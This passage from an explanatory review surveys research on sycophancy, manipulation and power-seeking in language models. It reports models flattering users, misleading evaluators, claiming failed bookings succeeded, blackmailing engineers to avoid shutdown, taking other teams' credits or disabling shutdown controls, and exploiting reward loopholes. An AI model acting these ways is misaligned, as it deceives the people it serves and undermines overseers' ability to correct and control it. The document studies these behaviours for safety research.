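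| Preference data | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as users | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three sets, the most common result was two equally validating answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that people generally prefer flattery. Much of the preference for validation comes from cases where the user is right. But they note that a model could still wrongly learn from good data to associate reward with agreement in general, rather than with agreeing with true claims.

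The differences between the datasets suggest that the choice of judges matters. On a website where people submit their own questions and vote on the replies, the bias was largest on invalid claims about morals and relationships, where it does the most harm. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) summarises several studies of live conversations with similar results, in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic assistants even when the flattery affected their decisions.

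### How a small preference grows

A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it will, starting from the optimum of RLHF, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot e^{r/\beta}$. Write $k$ for $1/\beta$, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ for an average over the starting model's answers, and $Z$ for the rescaling factor $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{kr}]$. For a prompt in which the user says something false, let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects him. The rate of agreement after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A e^{kr}]/Z$. Subtracting the rate before training gives

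$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A e^{kr}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{kr}]}{Z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A,\,e^{kr})}{Z}.$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement rises if the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have higher values of $e^{kr}$ than its other answers.

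When $k$ is small, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1+kr$ and $Z$ is close to 1, so the change is roughly $k\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A,r)$. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, and agreeing and correcting answers have average rewards $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$, the overall average reward is $p\bar r_1+(1-p)\bar r_0$. The covariance is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A,r) = p\,\bar r_1 - p\big(p\,\bar r_1+(1-p)\,\bar r_0\big) = p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0).$$

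If a model agrees 20% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and $k=0.1$, agreement rises by about $0.1\times0.2\times0.8\times1 = 0.016$, from 20% to 21.6%. The approximation gets worse as the weight on reward increases. At $k=1$ it gives 36%, while the exact figure in the earlier table is 40%.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting model is undecided and shrinks towards zero when it almost always agrees or almost always corrects. Firm knowledge therefore protects a model from learning to flatter. The direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer earns more reward. In the example, the starting model corrected four users out of five, and training still made it more agreeable. "Amplification" is a slightly misleading word because the starting model only has to flatter sometimes, even if it has no leaning towards flattery. OpenAI's evenly balanced base models could therefore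 learn to flatter as readily as Anthropic's, or more so.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the possible scale. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%. If we ignore ties and treat the data as one long series of choices between agreeing and correcting, the more validating answer wins 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry model. A model that starts at 20% agreement would then reach 26% at $k=1$, but 90% at $k=10$. (This overstates the problem, because much of the agreement in those pairs was deserved.)

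Under strong optimisation, average scores can be a poor guide to which answers training favours. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 10. Corrections average only 0.5, so at $k=0.1$ training slightly favours agreement. At $k=1$, the excellent corrections dominate, and agreement falls from 20% to less than 0.1%. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high scores could make agreement dominate even if corrections scored higher on average.

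Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, what matters is the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, rather than how often raters prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is lower than that of correction, because the one lopsided defeat lowers the average more than the nine narrow wins raise it.

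The experiments used existing tests in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. The accurate answers scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher for about 30–40%. The researchers then had a reward model choose the best of several answers from a separate language model. As the number of candidates grew, flattery became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reward gap could be a preference for an encouraging style.

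They also derive a correction. Subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim, and set it to

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \tfrac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{kr}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. This keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate while changing the rest of the trained model as little as possible. If every agreeing answer scores exactly one point more than every correction, the penalty is simply one point. It can't remove flattery that the starting model already had.

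Shapira and colleagues did not test this penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. In practice, the penalty would require a detector that recognises both agreement and false claims, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

They also conjecture that raters who share a misconception will mark down the answer that corrects it, so bias should be worst when the person who writes a question also judges the answers. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it.

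### Answers that persuade without being better

A model can win a rater over in ways other than agreeing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks where people struggle to spot errors. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The question-answering model learned from reward models based on human judgements. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. The researchers then hired people to check outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes per question and ten per program.

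The share of answers that evaluators accepted rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that was correct hardly changed. On reading questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the original model's answers and 65.1% of the trained model's when the reward model was made for the task. With a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgments, so they had a reason to be careful. The trained model had become better at choosing or inventing supporting evidence, and its programs had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

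The models were small (about 7 billion parameters) and may have had little room to become more accurate. When a model can't raise its score by being right more often, training can only reward it for looking right. A stronger model might improve at both, so the nearly flat accuracy may not hold for current systems.

Developers can also collect ratings directly from users, which are free and arrive continuously. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with language models playing the users. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. After a few rounds of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it endorsed extreme political views, encouraged users who wanted approval for harmful plans, and claimed that failed bookings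 had gone through, which pleased users because they couldn't see the failure.

In a variant of the counselling conversations, most simulated users rewarded sound advice and only a few rewarded encouragement. Background notes described these few as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to treat them differently while still giving everyone else good advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

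### The GPT-4o update

About five months after that paper, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

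OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

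A hypothetical example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores honest correction 0.3 points above flattery, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score flattery one point above correction. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, correction scores 0.17 points higher overall. If they make up 30%, flattery scores 0.09 points higher. Above about 23%, more training makes the model more flattering.

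OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the positive results from users. The release decision therefore relied on much the same kind of approval as the training had.

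### Newer sources of agreement

Much preference feedback now comes from AI judges, which can reward flattery because of how their instructions describe good behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write scoring rules for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong. The researchers selected 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. For each value, they trained one copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on rules that promoted it and another on rules that promoted its opposite.

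After 1,000 steps, copies of the first kind wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases and copies of the second kind in 36.9%. The first kind did so more often in all 20 pairs, and the gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had looked for values likely to cause it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Replacing human raters with written principles can therefore avoid the raters' bias or reintroduce it, depending on what the principles reward.

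Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training language models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The persona view would predict this if warm people in human text are also less willing to contradict others. The direct explanation is that raters or judges reward warmth and agreement together, and both explanations could be true.

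The same researchers at Meta measured sycophancy in 14 assistants, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were recent in early 2026. When the assistants had no information about the user, their rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so building an assistant does not produce a fixed level of sycophancy. The researchers then put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. When the profile matched the person in the question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding slightly reduced agreement, while a long personal one raised it, even if it came from a different person.

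These tests show that the same trained model can flatter users more or less depending on its input. Because the users were invented, the figures don't measure how often real people get bad advice.

### A wish for approval or a habit of agreeing

All these results could come from models with no desire for approval. The covariance formula gives the same answer whether a network predicts that users will be pleased or just agrees with them. Some of the behaviour looks more like habit than a desire to please. When asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 apologised for nearly all of its correct answers, although many people who ask that would rather hear that the answer was right. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a general habit of arguing persuasively would have been enough to mislead the evaluators.

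The targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found is closer to a wish for approval, because the model treated people differently depending on what they would reward. But training had rewarded that difference, and the model could tell the users apart from their background notes. A rule such as "encourage people who seem dependent" would have earned the same thumbs up. When the researchers gave trained models a private space for reasoning, some passages looked like strategic manipulation, but more often the reasoning was a distorted justification of whatever training had rewarded.

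The 2026 measurements are similarly ambiguous. On average, the 14 assistants gave unwarranted agreement to 34.2% of users who seemed closed to disagreement and to 14.0% of those who seemed open to it. A model that wants approval should behave this way, but so should one that imitates people, who also tend to avoid arguing with someone who won't listen. At least for the models in these studies, the safer explanation on present evidence seems to be a collection of habits triggered by cues about the user.

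The earlier test for a motive, which changes the consequences but keeps the situation looking the same, would suit this case. Researchers could take a model trained like Williams and colleagues' and give it a user with the same dependent traits and the same bad plan, plus a record showing that she has always given encouragement a thumbs down and frank advice a thumbs up. A model that wants her approval should give frank advice, while one with a habit of encouraging dependent people should still encourage her. It is just as important to test the reverse case, an independent user whose record shows that he rewards only encouragement.

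The record is a better test than a direct request for honesty, because a model may have learned to be frank whenever someone asks. Researchers would also need to run the same test on the model before feedback training, to see whether the training created any sensitivity to approval. If the ratings in the record came from a supervisor who disagreed with the user, the model's choice would show whose approval mattered to it.

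## Whether text about successful people teaches a model to seek power

A model that flatters its users may have learned this from raters, human text or both. A wish for money, influence or control is harder to trace to raters, because they seldom judge answers that would benefit the model. Human text, however, contains many accounts of people who wanted power and got it.

Biographies, business books, histories and novels dwell on successful people and how they raised money, found allies and dealt with rivals. A model that predicts such text well has to learn what these people want as well as how they pursue it.

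Post-training then trains the model to be capable and effective. If the effective people in its training text are mostly ambitious, the Assistant may take on their ambition along with their competence, even though nobody rewarded ambition. Marks and colleagues, who set out the persona view, include ambition and megalomania among the traits they expect to cause dangerous behaviour.

The persona view's version of Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose that 20% of the characters a model might play are ambitious, and that in the training text ambitious people succeed at a difficult plan 60% of the time and other people 30%. Reinforcing one success then raises the probability that the model is playing an ambitious character from 20% to 33%, and reinforcing a second raises it to 50%. The two-to-one ratio in success rates needn't hold in real life. Ambitious people who fail seldom get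 a biography, so the text may make ambition look more useful than it is.

But most of an assistant's work isn't like this. An ambitious person and a modest one would repair a spreadsheet formula in the same way, so rewarding the repair says nothing about which of them the Assistant is. The same books also describe cooperation, and they often condemn ruthlessness or show it ending badly. A model that predicts them well has to know that cheated partners sue and that readers dislike a bully. (It can also learn from them that successful bullies hide what they do.)

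The Assistant may not resemble tycoons. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and others, who found that models represent the Assistant similarly to helpful, professional kinds of people. That makes a power-hungry Assistant less likely by default, though the comparison may change with the job. Among professionals, an assistant told to maximise a company's profit most resembles an executive. Signs of success may also make a character more influential, since GPT-4.1 picked up traits more strongly from characters with ties to prestigious universities in the story-writing experiments described earlier.

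Imitated ambition might also stay within human bounds, but that is only partly reassuring. Most ambitious people want a promotion or a bigger house, get tired, and fear prison. A model that imitated them would have no reason to want all the world's computers. However, human ambition also includes Napoleon's, and ordinary ambition could do more harm in a system that runs as thousands of copies.

### Three reasons to take control

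If an agent preparing a sales forecast gives itself administrator rights over the whole company database, its log would look the same under three different explanations. The agent might be playing the sort of person who takes whatever control he can get. It might have worked out that it would finish the forecast sooner with those rights. Or it might have a habit, because attempts that began by obtaining wider access passed more often in training.

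The explanations predict different behavior if the experimenter makes the power useless, for example by putting all the sales figures in a folder that the agent can already open. They also predict different behavior in base models, which have not been trained with rewards.

| Source of the power-seeking | In a base model | When power can't help with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated ambition | Present, and stronger or weaker depending on the character | Continues, if the character would enjoy having power |
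| Reasoning that power would help | Present only when the text features someone who plans | Stops once the model sees that power is useless |
| Habit strengthened by reward | Absent | Continues where the situation resembles training |

Training on prediction doesn't reward a model for taking steps that lead to later results, as the forum essay *instrumentality makes agents agenty* explains, so base models should show little power-seeking beyond what they imitate. Perez and colleagues found that larger models express a desire for power, which fits this account, though such statements are weak evidence of a model's goals.

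Real models would not fit the table this neatly. A model may reason about the uses of power because it is imitating someone who does, and reward can strengthen a way of reasoning as well as a particular action. Still, if a model takes control when control is plainly useless, it must have some reason other than the task.

### How far imitated ambition spreads

An independent researcher tried to teach a model ambition directly. The training data were 6,000 prompts and answers in which a Machiavellian character advances his own position at work. A second language model removed examples that openly suggested malice, leaving mostly strategy. The researcher then fine-tuned two of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that had already been trained as an assistant.

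The tests covered five areas, with 50 to 100 prompts in each. The areas included allocating scarce resources, running a guild in a multiplayer game, and questions about oversight and shutdown. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 100 for covert power-seeking and for open malice. Both scores were low before the fine-tuning. Afterwards, power-seeking averaged 54 and malice 46, or 57 and 45 without the resource-allocation questions.

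The researcher concluded that a model can become power-seeking without becoming broadly malicious. The gap between the power-seeking and malice scores seems too small to support this strongly, since malice also rose a lot and a single judge gave both scores. The spread of power-seeking from office politics to gaming guilds is more informative. It suggests that the model learned something about a kind of person, as the persona view would predict, and not just what to do in meetings.

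The experiment doesn't test whether learning competence also teaches a model ambition, because the examples taught self-advancement directly. Testing that would require fine-tuning a second copy of the model on 6,000 examples of equally shrewd office work by someone with no interest in getting ahead. If this copy also began to gather influence in the gaming guild, that would be the first direct support for the argument that text about successful people teaches a model to seek power.

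### Power as a means

Older evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark built from text adventure games. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes it again. An agent reads a scene, picks an action from a list, and earns reward when it reaches one of the game's goals. Labels on 572,322 scenes record how each affects the people in the story, how much physical, financial and social influence the player has, and whether the player commits any of 13 kinds of ethical violation. Agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward were less moral, less concerned about others' wellbeing and less averse to power than an agent that chose actions at random.

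That comparison covers only the fully trained agents, so it doesn't show whether they became steadily more deceptive during training. It also reflects what the games' writers chose to reward. One goal in *Cliffhanger: Challenger of Tomorrow* is to kill a character named Renfrew. An agent instructed to behave ethically recognised the action that would achieve this goal but didn't take it. In games like these, human ideas about success influence the agent through the reward, even if it has never been trained to predict biographies.

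The task could also explain why Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices and lied in the simulated business mentioned earlier, since both helped raise the profit it was told to maximise. A model imitating a character from business writing might have done the same, and so might a model trained by reward to bargain hard. In a useful variation, the model could still talk to its competitors, but contracts would set its selling prices, so it would gain nothing from collusion. If it still tried to organise a cartel, that would be harder to explain by its instructions.

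*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a comparison much like this with ten recent models. Each model worked at a computer terminal on seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or saving a training run from termination. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the shutdown control. The researchers ran each model on each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 trials. Models took the shortcut in 86 trials (5.1%).

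When the rules permitted the shortcut, the published differences imply that models took it in 17 of 210 trials if it helped with the task and in one trial if it was useless, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 trials if the official procedure worked and in 37 if it didn't. Telling the models that the task was critical didn't affect the rate, which is a little surprising if they were acting out a drama.

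Individual trials support the same conclusion. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers could confirm from the record, the model had tried the official procedure first. When safe savings left the cloud budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in any of its 168 trials, so its conduct in the simulated business doesn't seem to reflect a general tendency to break rules. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all the cases.

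These results favour reasoning about the task over both other explanations, at least for finished assistants in short jobs. They are weaker evidence against imitated ambition than they appear, because the only useless shortcut tested was a spare credit transfer, and an ambitious person might care about rank and reputation but have no interest in that. The assistants had also been through training meant to discourage such behaviour, and the researchers tested no base models.

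### Blackmail and its models

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models acting as agents faced replacement, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The fictional scenarios gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it, so the model could have reasoned that it wouldn't reach the goal if somebody switched it off. Other companies' models did similar things and often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm, according to The Jerusalem Post.

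Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later looked for the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether the training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally rewarded such conduct, whether the conduct had spread from other training, or whether safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation. They settled mainly on the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses. They think the model therefore took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as AI characters in its pre-training text usually would.

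One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name Claude seems to have led the model to act as the character that safety training had shaped. Misbehaviour also declined during reinforcement learning, even in a comparison model without the new safety data. It should have increased if reward had been strengthening a habit of blackmail.

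Training against the habit directly worked poorly. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down very similar temptations, and the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell less when they chose the transcripts using the preference model from RLHF, which judged conduct in this setting poorly. When the assistant in the transcripts also talked about its values, the rate dropped to about 3%. This fits the persona view, because an explanation reveals more about a character than a refusal does. Another possible explanation is that reasons carry over to new situations more easily than examples do.

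Kutasov and colleagues attribute the model's expectations to science fiction about AI, and they reduced the blackmail by adding stories about AIs that behave well. But adding good examples can help whatever the cause, so the reduction doesn't show that science fiction was responsible. Fiction also has many human characters who use a secret to keep their jobs. The test with other names can't rule them out as the source, because the renamed character was still an AI. Researchers could give a base model the same scenario with a human employee who is about to lose his job. If the model wrote blackmail into the story about as often as it does for an AI character, fiction about AI would explain less of the behaviour than Anthropic believes.

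Models also behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real and not a test, according to the Jerusalem Post, which cites TechCrunch. This seems to count against the idea that they were acting out a dramatic story. A model that was only playing a scene might be expected to behave more dangerously when it thought it was being tested, although characters in stories also take their situations to be real.

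### Whether preferences or results add more

The best recent evidence comparing RLHF with outcome-based reinforcement learning follows one model through both in turn. A cleaner comparison would train one copy of the same base model by each method and measure how often each copy pursues instrumental goals. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 written scenarios to 16 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. In one scenario, the model manages a five-day project, a team member falls ill on the first day, and the boss may replace the model if he thinks the project will fail. GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed behaviour such as deceiving people, avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

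After supervised fine-tuning, 25.0% of the replies did. The share rose to 38.2% after direct preference optimisation and 46.1% at step 200 of the outcome-based reinforcement learning, then fell steadily to 11.8% in the finished model. In a larger version with 32 billion parameters, it fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, though Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between.

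The Olmo 3 team's preference pairs ranked a large model's answers above a very small one's, so they favoured competence rather than anyone's approval. The argument from text about success would therefore predict the rise in instrumental aims at the preference stage. But the evidence is thin. Eighteen scenarios changed from no to yes at this stage and eight from yes to no. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would come up about 8% of the time. The rise may also have come from other tendencies in the large model's answers, or the judge may have detected scheming more easily in better-written answers.

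The later fall counts against the claim that more training on results always means more power-seeking, but it is little evidence about long tasks. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct answers in mathematics or code gives a model hardly any reason to gather resources. Models can learn misconduct when an environment rewards it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with loopholes, including chances for a model to tamper with its reward or grade itself, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

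The measurement also has problems. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the finished model's replies but only 55% at step 200, so the height of the peak is very uncertain. Alparslan and colleagues also stopped every reply at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned at greater length, the judge may have seen less of what they decided to do. The series starts after supervised fine-tuning, so the base model's rate is unknown.

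### The missing experiment

A search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no controlled study that varied the amount of pre-training text about human success. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has the nearest design, but it varies text about AI systems. Researchers could apply the design to people by training several models on text that differs only in its share of biographies, business books and similar material.

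Removing those books would be a poor test because they also explain how companies, elections and armies work, and a model that doesn't know how people gain power will seem less interested in gaining it. A better experiment would keep that information and vary whether the ambitious people are the ones who succeed. Both versions of the training text would include the same number of ambitious people and the same number of successful people. In one version, the successful people would usually be ambitious. In the other, ambition and success would be unrelated, so many of the people who build large companies would do it because a town needs clean water, or because someone asked them to. Text about AI would be the same in both versions.

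All the models would then get the same post-training, which rewards competent work and never rewards gaining power. If training for competence also increases ambition, only the models trained on text about ambitious winners should become more power-seeking as they become more capable. The researchers should also test the base models, with the same characters in the prompt, to see whether post-training caused the power-seeking or only revealed it.

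The tests would need to include tasks where power is useful and tasks where it is useless but attractive, such as one that offers the model charge of other agents once the job is finished. Such behaviour may be rare. The researchers would need about 435 trials for each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% at the 5% significance level. They would also need to train several models on each version of the text, because two training runs can differ by chance.

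This would be expensive at full scale. Training an existing base model further on the altered biographies would cost much less, but that model would already have been trained on the ordinary ones. A difference between the groups would still be good evidence, while finding none might only mean that the altered biographies were too small a share of the model's training data.

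## Whether text about AI shapes how an AI behaves

Nobody has yet varied how often ambitious people succeed in a model's training text, but researchers have run much the same experiment with AI characters. A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. If it then works out how the Assistant would act from what it has read about AIs, novels about murderous computers could teach it to behave badly, and so could research papers warning that models may deceive their makers. Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025. (A misaligned AI is one that acts against the intentions of the people it works for.)

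Text about AI can shape a model's behavior only if the model learns to act in line with statements about an AI. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Some evidence also comes from inside models, where parts of the network that respond to text about chatbots such as Alexa, or about computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active when the model talks to a user.

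### A secret goal of making paperclips

In an example from Marks and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. The researchers wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". It reasoned that nobody could detect this goal unless it raised the subject, then gave the user an ordinary, modest answer about how it approaches conversations.

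An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it "extremely implausible" that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged this particular goal. It would rarely come up in conversations about code or essays, and would be even less likely to score well. They think the network represented the Assistant as an AI and, when it had to produce a secret goal for the Assistant, generated one that AIs in its training text often have.

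The example is poor evidence that Claude has a hidden goal, because the researchers had already written that there was a secret and the model only had to say what it was. If the unfinished sentence had belonged to a different kind of character, the model might have confessed to something typical of that character. The example is still good evidence of where the paperclips came from, and the association isn't confined to this prompt. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and maximise paperclip production.

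### Training models on different text about AI

Testing whether such text affects behaviour requires changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The first model was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 negatively. This removed 9.3% of the pre-training documents, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest. The other two models were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

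Other language models wrote the synthetic documents in the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. In each, an AI faces a choice, and the text explains why the AI takes one option and avoids the other.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, a model designing its own successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The bad option always brings something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 were based on a textbook, and the researchers kept their situations out of the documents to test whether any effect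 would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Text about AI | Bad option chosen, situations covered by the documents | Bad option chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered. Text about badly behaved AIs added six points on the covered situations and nothing on the others. Perhaps the web already contains so much about dangerous AI that a little more makes hardly any difference.

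The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A model that always picked the first option would also choose the bad one half the time, because the researchers presented the options in both orders. An average near 50% could also hide strong leanings that differ from question to question. So the experiment gives little sign that ordinary text produces an AI set on scheming. It suggests that ordinary text leaves a small model with no firm idea of what an AI would do, and that a fairly small amount of additional text can supply one.

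Synthetic documents can still change a model's answers when they are added late in training. Tice and colleagues also made versions that were trained on the documents only in mid-training, or only in a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These versions were trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the other versions, yet the base models' answers changed more the later the documents were added. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating pre-training.

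All the models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples late worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout training. In a comparison of timings after post-training, models chose the bad option 13.2% of the time when the examples were spread throughout and 15.2% when they came at the very end.

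After post-training, even the model trained throughout on extra text about bad AIs chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a kind of misconduct may make it easier to find and suppress in later training. But when they added the same kind of text only late in training, some of the increase in bad answers remained after post-training.

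### What a choice between two answers can show

A model could do well on these questions without caring about the outcomes. In the question about the successor, the good option is described as making the new model "genuinely aligned". A model trained on billions of tokens in which AIs choose options worded like that could learn to recognise the wording. The textbook questions involve different situations, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them too, in much the same style.

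The questions also ask the model to pick an action, but its choice has no effect. No question varied the consequences of an action while keeping the situation the same, so the results can't show whether the model acts from a motive or a habit. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for long tasks with tools, where a model has to plan and carry out a bad action. They also trained only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

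OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then taught all three to reason, using example answers and outcome-based reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

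On the multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though they were closer together than in the original study and gave far fewer bad answers overall. The order did not hold in tests that required more than choosing an answer. In conversation, the two copies trained on documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on none. The copy trained on documents about good AIs was better at resisting blackmail, but the one trained on documents about bad AIs did better in a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In tests where the model worked as an agent and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

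Stories of bad AIs did not make the model worse, as they should have if it simply copied the AIs it had read about. OpenAI tentatively suggests, much as Tice and colleagues did for their odd result, that documents of either kind may make misconduct more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more quickly from later training. The documents might also have taught the model to recognise safety tests.

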